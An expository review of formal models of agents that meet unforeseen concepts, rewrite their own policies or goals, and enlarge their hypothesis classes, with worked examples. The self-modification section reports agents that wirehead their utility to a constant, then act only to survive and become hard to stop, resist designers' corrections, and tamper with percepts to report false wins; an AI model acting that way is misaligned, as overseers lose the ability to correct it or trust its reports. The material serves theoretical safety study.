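Piermont's patient knows that C1 and C2 are variants of C, but an agent that hears a new term often has to work out how it fits into the old model. In *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020), the agent suspects that it is unaware of some things and represents them with "shadow propositions", placeholders whose content it can't describe. When it hears a new term, it decides which placeholder the term might match.

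Suppose a new employee is certain that there are exactly two office rules she hasn't heard about, one in force and one abolished. A colleague then mentions "the Friday rule". If she is 70% sure that this term refers to the rule in force, her probability that the Friday rule is in force is 0.7. That number depends only on how she interprets the term. She had no earlier belief about the Friday rule, and the beliefs she did have don't determine the number.

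An agent that hears a new term also learns that it was missing something. For example, a chess player sees her opponent move his king and rook in a single turn. She is 80% sure that she knows all the rules, in which case the move is illegal. If there is a rule she doesn't know, she thinks the move is as likely to be legal as not. Her probability that it is illegal is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A spectator then mentions that chess has a rule called castling, without explaining it. In Halpern and Piermont's model, she drops every state in which she was fully aware and conditions on the rest, so her probability that the move is illegal falls to 0.5. The odds of illegal to legal fall from 9:1 to 1:1, although she was aware of both possibilities throughout.

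For this reason, Halpern and Piermont reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. But if the player had been certain she knew all the rules, their model would not constrain her new beliefs, just as ordinary conditioning does not constrain beliefs after an event of probability zero.

### Expecting surprises one can't describe

An agent that is aware of its own unawareness can prepare for a discovery without knowing what it will be. To do so, it needs a probability that something unforeseen will happen and a utility for that event. Karni and Vierø (2016) gave a foundation for inferring both numbers from the agent's choices, even though the agent can't imagine the unknown consequence, which may not exist.

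A record of earlier discoveries offers some basis for the probability. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies an agent that samples one object at a time and doesn't know in advance what kinds there are. Suppose it has made T observations and found k kinds, and has seen kind j nⱼ times. One rule from the statistics of species discovery sets

P(next is new) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

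P(next is kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

The number θ sets how strongly the agent expects novelty at the start, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much each new kind leads it to expect more. Schipper shows which preferences correspond to this rule, so one can work out both numbers from an agent's choices.

Suppose a birdwatcher has seen six sparrows, three robins and a heron. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the next bird belongs to a new species with probability 2.5/11, or about 0.23. It is a sparrow with probability 5.5/11 and a robin with probability 2.5/11. If it belongs to a new species, the probabilities for the bird after that are 5.5/12 for a sparrow and 2.5/12 for a robin. Their ratio hasn't changed, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism. The rule also assigns probabilities that reverse Bayesianism leaves open, giving 0.5/12 to the newly found species and 3/12 to another new species.

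The rule assumes that the order of observations doesn't matter, which is reasonable if the agent samples the same way each time. If somebody releases a shipment of exotic birds, or the birdwatcher buys much better binoculars, the old record no longer indicates how often to expect a new species. The estimate is therefore least reliable when there is an external change or a self-modification.

The value of a surprise is harder to estimate. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) considers agents that choose actions using causal models that may be wrong. In one example, a British governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start to breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the city ends up with more snakes than before. The governor's model doesn't include breeding, so he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets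 −5.

A governor who allows for surprises adds two things to his calculation. He gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing an outcome that he can't explain, and he gives any such discovery the value v\*. If W(a) is the value of the action according to the models he knows, including its effect on his later choices, he now values the action at

ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × W(a)

Suppose he cares only about the immediate result, and thinks that the bounty has a 20% chance of surprising him while doing nothing has none. The bounty is then worth 0.2v\* − 0.8, and he prefers it to doing nothing if v\* is greater than −6. He offers the bounty if he sets v\* at −5, but not if he sets it at −10. His decision therefore depends on v\*, which he can't calculate from his model.

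Halpern and colleagues describe v\* as the agent's best guess about the value of having to abandon its current view. The agent could base this guess on how earlier surprises turned out, or on what happened to others in similar positions. The agent can't base it on a list of possible discoveries and their utilities, because it would then already be aware of them. The same limit applies to Schipper's sketch of a player who suspects an unknown move. An agent's choices may reveal the v\* it acts on, but not whether that guess is any good.

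The model also uses the same v\* for every action. A governor might reasonably think a surprise from a citywide policy would be worse than one from a small trial, but he can express this only by changing the probabilities. These can change with experience, though the model doesn't specify how they should.

Some agents never see an outcome that they can't explain. Another of the paper's examples is like a machine with two levers. The agent believes that one lever pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay out 50% of the time. If she keeps pulling the right-hand lever, its results suggest that the left-hand one is better, so she switches. The left-hand lever's results then lead her to switch back in the same way, and this goes on forever. Over time she could notice that both levers pay out half the time, which neither of her hypotheses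 predicts. But Bayesian updating only compares the two hypotheses with each other, and neither rules out any single result.

### Adding a variable to a learned model

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) presents an early working version of these ideas. In a factored decision problem, each state is an assignment of values to a set of variables, and the agent learns which variables influence which. The paper's agent starts unaware of most of the variables and actions, and an expert who knows the whole problem helps it.

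In one test problem, a robot has to fetch coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. When the robot performs badly, an expert may tell it that another action would have been better, which can reveal an action the robot had never heard of. If the expert recommends the umbrella on one occasion and advises against it on another, and the two situations look identical to the robot, the robot asks which variable differed and learns about rain. It also asks for a new variable when states it can't tell apart give different rewards.

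A new variable causes a problem for the robot's records, because it never observed whether it was raining in the past. Innes and Lascarides could have had it estimate the missing values, but this would require repeated passes through its whole history. If it instead used only recent data to judge explanations that involve rain, it would tend to favour them just because it had scored them on less data. Their algorithm therefore throws away the old counts and keeps the conclusions that the robot drew from them:

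- **Causes.** Suppose the robot had given 0.6 to the hypothesis that only the umbrella affects whether it gets wet, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that only its location does. The algorithm moves a tenth of each to a version that adds rain. The four hypotheses then have probabilities of 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04.
- **Effects.** The old model's predictions become a small number of imaginary observations, which real ones gradually outweigh.
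- **Values.** The robot keeps its estimate of how good each state is and assumes at first that rain makes no difference to it.

The first of these applies reverse Bayesianism to hypotheses. Rain refines the robot's states, but it expands the robot's set of hypotheses about causes, and the probabilities of the two old hypotheses stay in a ratio of 3 to 2. A new action is easier to handle because the robot has no old data about it and can start from a default prior.

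Innes and Lascarides compared this agent with one that reset its transition model and its values after each discovery. The coffee problem has six variables and four actions, and the agents began with one of each. They also tested a factory problem with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action, in which the agents began with one variable and four actions. In both problems, the agent that kept its conclusions reached near-optimal behaviour sooner, though the agent that started over also eventually learned the optimal policy in the coffee problem. Because that agent discarded both its model and its values, the comparison doesn't show which was more useful to keep.

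A more tolerant expert in the coffee problem never mentioned the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without it. Innes and Lascarides prove that if every variable matters to the optimal policy, the agent's long-run loss falls to a level the expert tolerates. They assume that the expert is cooperative, never wrong and fully informed.

Lascarides and other colleagues have since worked on robots that learn unfamiliar concepts while a person corrects them. Some newer systems need less outside help. EvoOntology, for example, learns from records of earlier tasks instead of from an expert. In the theoretical model in *Unintended Consequences*, the governor has no expert either, but the modeller has to specify in advance which causal model the governor will adopt after the bounty fails.

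## Agents that can rewrite their policy or their goals

An agent that can rewrite itself can choose to change without waiting for an opponent's move or an expert's hint, so it needs a way to compare its current self with what it could become. The best-known formal models of this choice let an agent replace its policy or its utility function, and their guarantees depend on its ontology staying fixed.

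### Actions that select the next policy

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action consists of a world action, which affects the environment, and a choice of the policy that the agent will use at the next step. In a single action, a chess program might move a knight and install a new version of itself to choose its next move. To stay as it is, it selects its current policy again.

A policy here is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An agent that learns by a fixed procedure therefore doesn't change its policy, however much its behaviour changes with experience. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its policy, because it can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

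An action can contain only the name of the next policy, not the policy itself. If actions contained policies, there would be at least as many histories as policies, because histories include past actions. But a policy assigns an action to every history. With two possible actions and n histories there are 2ⁿ policies, which is more than n, and Cantor proved the same for infinite sets. So there would also have to be more policies than histories, which is a contradiction. Everitt and colleagues avoid this contradiction with a set of names, such as the texts of all computer programs, and a function that assigns a policy to each name. Some policies have no name, so the agent can't choose them.

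In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its future self then does whatever is best according to that function. Utility functions need no names, because the histories they score contain only world actions and percepts, not utility functions. Choosing goals gives an agent no less freedom than choosing policies. For any ordinary policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 if the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise, so a change of goal can bring about any change in behaviour.

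### Three ways to value a modification

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After every move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its initial utility function equals this reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

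Whether it does so depends on how it values actions. In the standard setting, the value of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[u(h, a, e) + γ V(h, a, e)]

where e is the next percept, u is the utility at this step, and V is the value of everything after it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. If the agent can modify itself, it has to settle which utility function u stands for, and which policy it expects to choose the later actions in V.

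Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.6 per move, and careless play earns 0.1. Playing well forever is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent could also make a good move while typing the command. Its future self would have no reason to play well, since every move would give it the maximum utility. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which would value the two options as follows:

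| Agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future one | Current or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its current one | Its future one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, so it expects a score of 1 each time, or 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. The ignorant agent scores future steps with its present utility function but overlooks that its behaviour will change. The realistic agent expects one good move followed by careless ones, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5.

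### Which agents harm themselves

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function and prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in every situation, because it achieves the maximum possible value. After the switch, the agent may do anything, since all behavior earns the same utility. In the worst case, it tries only to survive so that it can keep receiving its new utility, and it becomes hard to stop.

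An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It doesn't seek out harmful modifications, but it has no reason to avoid them, so it may damage itself by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself typically build agents of this kind.

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies that are also optimal by its original goal. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent selects a new policy that acts badly after some percept. It could have taken the same world action and kept its old policy, which would be at least as good after every other percept and better after this one. Since the model gives every percept a positive probability, keeping the old policy has a higher expected value, so the agent's choice wasn't optimal. The same argument applies at every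 later step.

The guarantee covers only the histories that the agent produces, so the agent may adopt a policy that would blunder in positions it will never reach. Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies the agent, but this is also true of ignorant agents, which can have harmful optimal policies as well. The stronger theorem covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent. It doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened, because this changes the agent's percepts and not its utility function.

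Keeping the original goal is a drawback if the goal was wrong. A realistic agent resists designers who want to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it prefers to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to convert a goal into one that accepts updates. The proof extends to partially observable environments, as long as the agent can fully observe its goal.

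### Small errors that grow

These results assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption. They study an agent whose initial policy has an expected value within ε of the best possible. They prove that by step t, the agent may have changed so much that its expected loss from then on is as high as

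min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most any agent can lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term starts at 0.1 and passes the maximum of 10 at step 45.

A series of policies, each of which selects the next, shows that an agent can come close to this bound. With these numbers, the first 44 policies take an action worth 1, and all later ones take an action worth 0. From step 45 onwards the agent earns nothing, so it loses the full 10. Discounted to the first step, however, that loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. By contrast, an agent that can't modify itself, and whose policy is within 0.1 of the best in every situation, would lose at most 0.1 at step 45.

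The bound describes the worst case, and many agents would do better. Tětek and colleagues point out that the loss matters if the designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable, but not if they value the future as little as the discount factor implies.

Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function selects successors that optimise perfectly for the same function, so the error stays the same size. With γ = 0.9, a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 per step leads to a total loss of at most 0.2, counted from any time step. If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65.

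That last bound is useful only if the errors are small, and a missing distinction can cause large errors. At the gate, the two-state robot assigns a retry a 0.5 chance of success when the true chance is 0. With an error of 0.5, the formula gives an upper bound of about 16.4 on the loss, which is no help because the loss can't exceed 10 anyway.

### What the model holds fixed

Everitt and colleagues assume that utilities and beliefs are modification-independent. Two histories with the same world actions and percepts have the same utility and the same probabilities for the next percept, however the agent modified itself. The assumption about utilities means the designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent remains free to make harmless changes such as speeding up its code. They describe the assumption about beliefs as mainly technical.

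The proof of the theorem about realistic agents compares an agent that changes its policy with one that takes the same world action and keeps its policy, and it assumes that both can expect the same percepts. This assumption fails once the robot with the crate fits a colour sensor, because the same movements in the same warehouse then give it different percepts.

The sets of world actions and percepts are also fixed, and every policy, belief and utility function takes histories built from these two sets as its input. The agent can therefore change its policy and goals, but not the terms in which it models the world. It can still change how it organises its experience within those terms. For example, the robot could switch from a program that ignores earlier failures to one that gives up on a crate after the first failure, because its history already contains the failures. But it can't select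 a policy that responds to a colour reading if none of its possible histories contains one.

In other models, too, the agent can't change every part of itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that in Schmidhuber's work and an early model by Orseau and Ring, the agent rewrites its program but can't alter the hardware that runs it.

### Judging a new ontology by current goals

Without the restriction, an action could select a new set of percepts. The theorems above do not cover this case, so what follows is an analysis of how their model would have to change. To evaluate such an action, a realistic agent must assign probabilities to the new percepts and utilities to the histories that contain them, and predict how its successor will respond to the new percepts. But its belief, its utility function and the policies it can name are defined only for the old histories.

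How much is missing depends on the form of the change. If the robot adds colour to its position readings, the change is a refinement. The robot can still apply its old utility function by deleting the colours from each new history, so it lacks only the forecasts. If a new sensor can report a place that wasn't in the robot's old ontology, the change is an expansion, and the robot has no utility for being there, just as the coffee drinker had none for oat drink. If the robot swaps its position sensor for a colour sensor, the change is a replacement. The robot then can't use a goal of reaching the aisle to score any new history, because the new histories don't record where it is. It needs a mapping that translates the goal into the new terms.

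Judging every change by the agent's current goals works for realistic agents, but it can go wrong even in a refinement, where the goal carries over, because the agent's forecasts come from the old ontology. Suppose the robot picks a crate from a pile and earns one point if it gets the crate through the gate within three attempts. A colour sensor would let it pick a red crate every time, at a penalty of 0.2 points per crate.

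| | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Value according to the two-state model | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Value according to the four-state model | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the two-state model, each attempt is an independent coin toss, so the robot has a 0.875 chance of getting through and the colour readings are useless. The robot therefore declines the sensor. A robot with the four-state model would buy the sensor, or keep it if it already had one. The two robots have the same goal, and each makes the right choice according to its own model.

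The disagreement between the two models can be settled if both make predictions about the same record. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an agent should judge a change to its utility function by the future consequences, but should learn its model of the environment from its history. The robot's record of failures at the gate fits the four-state model much better than the two-state one, so the robot can adopt the four-state model first and then decide about the sensor, with its goal unchanged.

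This procedure works only if the four-state model is among the robot's candidates. Even then, the robot can't tell from the record that colour is the hidden variable behind the failures. Let q be the robot's probability that a colour sensor would reveal the variable. If the sensor is useless, the robot succeeds half the time, so buying it is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 − 0.2. This is more than 0.5 only if q is above 0.4. The robot has never had a colour reading, so it has to get q from something other than the record. An agent has the same problem with any new percept whose value it can't foresee.

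Even with a complete description of its successor, an agent might not be able to prove that the successor will reason correctly. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that requires proof, before it rewrites its code, that every judgement the new version makes will be correct. By Löb's theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system can't prove its own soundness, so the machine can't prove even that its current reasoning is sound. One way to reduce the difficulty is to restrict which parts of its code the machine may rewrite, but this again exempts part of the agent from modification.

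### Describing every version of the agent in one space

Another answer is to describe the world and all possible versions of the agent in one fixed space. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) propose a model in which the environment computes the agent and can modify it. As Fallenstein and Soares summarise it, a policy from a fixed set describes the agent at each moment, and the environment gives the probability of the next policy. If a robot gains a new sensor, another policy in the set describes it. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain that such a model might be necessary because a self-improving agent may eventually want to spread itself over many computers, so that no single part of it fills the role of "the agent".

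Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a particularly explicit version. The state of the agent includes everything it can rewrite:

- the program that solves its tasks
- its memory and data
- the procedure that evaluates candidate changes
- the interpreter that runs its code
- the procedure that proposes improvements

A fixed rule maps each complete state to the next. The rule can use an external resource A, such as a database of answers to certain questions.

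Lu proves that a single machine with access to A can simulate the whole process, however often the agent rewrites itself. The machine stores the agent's current interpreter and improver as data and runs whatever they specify. So if the process always ends with a correct answer to some class of yes-or-no questions, those questions were already computable from A. Rewriting can make the agent much faster and give it new internal concepts, but it can't let the agent compute anything that isn't computable from A.

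Adding a sensor does more than rewrite the agent, because it brings in information. Lu treats the sensor as a second resource E and shows that the enlarged process can answer only what is computable from A and E together. An agent can gain from E without changing its code, for example by passing questions on to it. But no rewrite can make up for information that the agent doesn't have. Lu proves that an exact rule from observations to answers exists only if situations that look the same always require the same answer. Suppose a gate lets in only red crates, and a robot without a colour sensor can't tell red crates from blue ones before its first attempt. However it is reprogrammed, the robot has to get a sensor or try the gate to find out which crates will get in.

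The outer space therefore contains every ontology that the agent could adopt by rewriting its code. But the agent still has to compare them, and another of Lu's results limits how well it can. Lu proves that if concepts are programs that answer yes or no for every input, no general procedure can take any two of them and return a finite list of inputs that is certain to expose a difference if there is one.

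To see why, take any computer program. Let the first concept always answer no, and let the second answer yes to the number t if the program halts within t steps. The two concepts differ on some input exactly when the program halts. Running the second concept on the finite list of inputs would therefore show whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no general method can do. So an agent that holds the complete code of two ontologies may be unable to tell whether they draw the same distinctions. The result doesn't rule out comparisons in particular cases. If the agent already knows that two concepts differ, it can find an example by trying inputs one at a time.

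The same kind of argument applies to an agent that keeps revising its answer to a question. It may settle on the right answer, but it has no general way to determine that it won't revise it again. Lu also notes that a changed representation requires additional justification. In one of the paper's protocols, a learner can prove that it no longer needs its teacher, but the proof depends on a known, fixed set of features. If the learner changes those features, it must establish the proof's premises again.

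Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that strong self-modification would leave nothing fixed, because it would alter how a system distinguishes its own features and recognises itself as the same system. Perrier represents updating, drawing distinctions and self-description as operators on a space of states. A modification is strong if, for every feature, the result depends on whether the system is updated before or after that feature is picked out. But the update changes only the state, not the operator that draws the distinctions. Even a light switch meets the definition if its two positions are labelled 1 and 2, the update flips it, and it describes itself by its label. The main corollary, that a system's description of its updated state differs from its updated description, only restates that updating and self-description don't commute. Perrier likens this to the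 liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but two different descriptions aren't a contradiction. Perrier concedes that the existing self-improving systems discussed in the paper don't reach the strong case.

A more practical difficulty is that the modeller still has to define a goal on the outer space. If its states are strings of bits, "one point for reaching the aisle" has to become a function of bit strings that gives the right score for every possible version of the robot, including those without a position sensor. Writing that function requires the modeller to solve the problem of translating the goal at design time instead of when the robot changes.

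The agent also needs beliefs about the outer space, which has to contain the agent itself. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement because it considers all computable environments but isn't computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that its hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains another AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a variant, reflective AIXI, that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. But this variant still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement. An agent with limited computing power can consider only some of the hypotheses in the outer space. It may modify itself to consider more, and *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when it can still learn reliably after that change.

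## Agents that enlarge the set of hypotheses they can learn

An agent that considers more hypotheses is more likely to have a good one among them, but it also needs more data to find that one. Learning theory makes this trade-off precise in terms of the agent's hypothesis class, the set of all predictors it can output. An agent that refines its ontology usually enlarges this class, because its predictions can depend on each new distinction.

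### Learning a threshold from examples

Suppose a person wants to predict whether milk is fresh from the number of hours the carton has been open. For each number *a*, her hypothesis class contains the rule "fresh if open for less than *a* hours". She has *m* example cartons, knows how long each has been open and whether its milk is fresh, and picks a threshold *a* that fits all of them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, work out how many examples she needs if some threshold a\* is always right. Take the stretch of ages just below a\* that contains a fraction ε of all cartons, and the matching stretch just above it. If her examples include at least one carton from each stretch, her threshold can't fall outside them, so she misjudges at most a fraction ε of cartons. The chance that all m examples miss one particular stretch is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at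 most e^(−εm). The chance that they miss either stretch is at most twice that, and it is no greater than δ if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε

To be 95% confident of an error rate of at most 5%, she needs 74 cartons.

The formula doesn't depend on how long people usually keep milk open, so the 74 examples are enough for any distribution of ages, as long as her examples and the cartons she will judge later come independently from the same distribution. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner has a guarantee like this one, where the number of examples needed can depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. Such a guarantee is called distribution-free. If no hypothesis in the class is perfect, the learner's error only has to come within ε of the lowest error of any hypothesis in the class.

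### VC dimension

The amount of data a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of its hypothesis class rather than the number of hypotheses, since there are infinitely many thresholds. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, it contains a hypothesis that gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single carton, since some threshold labels it fresh and another labels it sour. They can't shatter two, because no threshold labels the younger carton sour and the older one fresh, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

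A class that shatters many points is hard to learn because it contains a hypothesis for every way of labelling them. Suppose it shatters 2m points, all equally likely, and the learner sees m examples. At least half of the points are missing from the examples. If coin tosses decide the labels, the learner gets half of the missing points wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 1/4. From this, Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, derives that for every learner there is a distribution on which it has at least a 1/7 chance of an error above 1/8, even though a hypothesis in the class makes no errors.

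A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no number of examples is enough for all distributions, and the class isn't PAC learnable. Sutherland adds that the distribution that is too hard may change with the number of examples, so there need not be a single distribution on which the learner fails no matter how many examples it gets.

A hypothesis class with finite VC dimension is guaranteed to be learnable. If the VC dimension is d, a learner that minimises its error on m examples finds a hypothesis whose error is within √(d/m) of the best in the class, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

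### A learner that edits itself

These results take the hypothesis class as given. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, by Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin, asks what happens when the learner can change it. The paper divides a learner into five parts that it might edit:

- **Representation:** the hypothesis class and the features it uses.
- **Architecture:** how information flows between the learner's components.
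- **Algorithm:** the rules by which it updates its predictor.
- **Substrate:** the machine it runs on, including its memory.
- **Metacognition:** the procedure that chooses which edits to consider and approves them.

The learner makes an edit if and only if it can prove, from its finite data, that the edit immediately raises its utility. Utility is a score for the learner's present state. It might combine the fit to the data with speed or memory use, and it needn't reflect the accuracy of future predictions. The rule resembles that of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the Gödel machine compares a rewrite with continuing to search for a better one. This learner compares the edit only with its current state, so it may accept a change that raises its utility now but makes later learning harder. The paper calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

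Edits to the representation are the closest to a change of ontology, and edits to the other parts matter largely through their effect on the representation. A new architecture affects learnability by changing which predictors the learner can produce. A new algorithm can't make a class with infinite VC dimension learnable. The substrate is partly an exception, because a learner can lose the ability to learn a class by moving to a machine with fixed memory. A machine with N memory states can store at most N different rules, however many examples it gets, so it can't learn arbitrary thresholds on the whole numbers, although that class still has a VC dimension of 1.

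### The reachable set

A hypothesis class is reachable if a self-editing learner could arrive at it from its starting state through a series of edits that its rule accepts. The paper's main theorem is that a learner that modifies its own representation keeps its distribution-free learning guarantee if and only if the union of all its reachable classes has finite VC dimension. This union contains every predictor the learner could ever output.

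Suppose first that the VC dimension of the union is at most K. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every predictor in the union is within about √((K + ln(1/δ))/m) of its true error. This bound holds for all the predictors at once, so it applies whichever edits the learner makes and in whatever order. The predictor with the lowest training error in the learner's final class therefore has a true error close to the lowest in that class.

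Now suppose the VC dimension of the union is infinite. Then for any number of examples m, the reachable predictors shatter some set of 2m points, and the coin-tossing argument shows that m examples are too few for some distribution.

Capping the VC dimension of each hypothesis class doesn't prevent overfitting if the agent can switch between classes. For example, a learner could have one class for every finite set of whole numbers, each containing a single rule that answers "yes" for exactly the numbers in that set. Each class has a VC dimension of 0, since a single rule can't give a point two different labels. But the union of the classes has infinite VC dimension, so a learner that can switch to whichever class fits its data can memorise any set of examples. An agent that replaces one small ontology with another can therefore overfit as badly as one that keeps adding to a large ontology.

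### Raising the degree of a polynomial

In the paper's example, the learner classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. For the cartons, a positive value could mean "fresh" and a negative one "sour". A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so its prediction can switch between fresh and sour up to d times as a carton ages. The class of these degree-d classifiers has a VC dimension of d + 1, according to NTUA's lecture slides *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018). The learner may raise the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility.

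With 1,000 examples, the error bound grows as follows, again without constants and logarithms:

| Degree | VC dimension | √((d + 1)/1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Each class contains the one before it, so raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the training data and often improves it. At degree 999, the learner can fit any labels on 1,000 cartons of different ages. The bound on its error rate is then at least 1, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

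A useless upper bound doesn't prove that the learner will do badly. With 1,000 examples, Sutherland's lower bound of 1/8 applies once the VC dimension reaches 2,000, which happens at degree 1,999. A learner that values only its fit to these examples would stop before then, because raising the degree above 999 can't improve the fit. If it receives more data, though, it may start raising the degree again, and its capacity can then grow as fast as its data.

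To prove that a learner will enlarge its class without limit, the paper needs an extra assumption about utility. The learner must value capacity itself, for example through

utility = α × (1 − training error) + β × g(VC dimension)

where α and β are positive and g always increases. The proof also assumes that from any class, some edit raises the VC dimension by at least one and lets the learner fit its current data perfectly. Each such edit provably increases utility, so the learner accepts it, and then the next one. The destructive result therefore applies to agents that prize flexibility for its own sake. A designer has little reason to reward this directly, although a reward for acquiring new features or tools could have a similar effect.

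Even for an agent like this, "unlearnable" has a limited meaning. The class of all polynomial classifiers isn't PAC learnable, but NTUA gives it as an example of a nonuniformly learnable class, in which the number of examples needed may depend on which hypothesis the learner has to match. A learner that penalises high degrees can match a good threshold with little data and a good polynomial of degree 50 with more. It loses only the guarantee that the same number of examples will be enough whichever polynomial is best.

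### Two gates for accepting an edit

The paper proposes replacing the learner's acceptance rule with one that has two conditions, or gates:

1. **Validation.** On a separate set of validation examples, the new predictor's error must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε\_V + τ.
2. **Capacity.** The new class must lie within a fixed family of predictors whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples m.

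Here ε\_V bounds how far the validation error of any predictor in the family is likely to be from its true error, and τ is a margin. In the worst case, the old predictor's validation error is too high by ε\_V and the new one's is too low by ε\_V, so a measured gain of 2ε\_V + τ means a true gain of at least τ. Because the bound covers the whole family at once, the learner can test any number of edits on the same validation set if it fixed the cap and the margin beforehand.

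Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, so the learner eventually stops accepting edits. If it starts with an error of 0.4, the best predictor in the family has an error of 0.1, and τ is 0.05, it accepts at most six edits.

The first gate is strict when data are scarce. Suppose the cap is 10, the constant in the bound is 1, and the learner has 1,000 validation examples and wants 95% confidence. Then ε\_V is about 0.11, and an edit has to reduce the validation error by 0.23 plus the margin. With 100,000 examples, the required reduction is only 0.023 plus the margin. A learner with little data will therefore reject many edits that would have helped.

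The rule can also stop too early. It guarantees that the final predictor is close to the best one in the learner's final class, but that may be much worse than the best one the cap allows. For example, a learner that tries one more degree at a time stops when the next degree brings no gain, even if adding five would.

The cap can grow with the number of examples, m. If K(m) is m/100, the learner may use polynomials of degree up to 9 with 1,000 examples and up to 99 with 10,000, and √(K/m) remains 0.1. But the learner must not be able to loosen the rule, so the paper requires that the approval procedure either can't change or accepts only changes to itself that preserve the cap.

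Enforcing the cap is difficult because the VC dimension of a complicated learner is hard to calculate. One can use an upper bound based on the number of adjustable parameters, but this works only for some kinds of predictor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rules based on sin(θx) that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. The bound also has to hold for the union of all the classes that pass the gate.

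The published paper contains no experiments, but an earlier version described a simulation of the two gates. A learner with 150 training and 60 validation examples raised the degree of its polynomial step by step up to 30, on data in which 35% of labels were flipped. The simulation compared it with a "destructive" learner that accepted any increase in capacity that didn't raise its training loss. The cap was set at 31. If capacity is the degree plus one, no edit could exceed that cap and only the validation gate could have stopped the learner, which makes the simulation a poor test of the capacity gate.

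The paper acknowledges a broader objection from practitioners, that modern neural networks often predict well on new data with far more capacity than these worst-case bounds allow, because their training favours some predictors over others. The paper argues that a learner which repeatedly enlarges its class accumulates risk that this tendency can't reliably offset. That is plausible, but none of the theorems measures how such risk accumulates on the kinds of data learners usually encounter.

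### What a larger class leaves out

If an agent with a finite set of states can learn any yes-or-no rule over them, the VC dimension of its hypothesis set equals the number of states. The robot with the crate goes from 2 states to 4 when it starts to distinguish red from blue, so it needs roughly twice as many examples for the same error bound. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 states, which is too many for 1,000 examples, so the ontology an agent needs can be finer than its data can support.

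A learnable class can also be too coarse. The guarantee is only relative to the best predictor in the class, and even the best predictor available to the two-state robot is wrong about retries at the gate.

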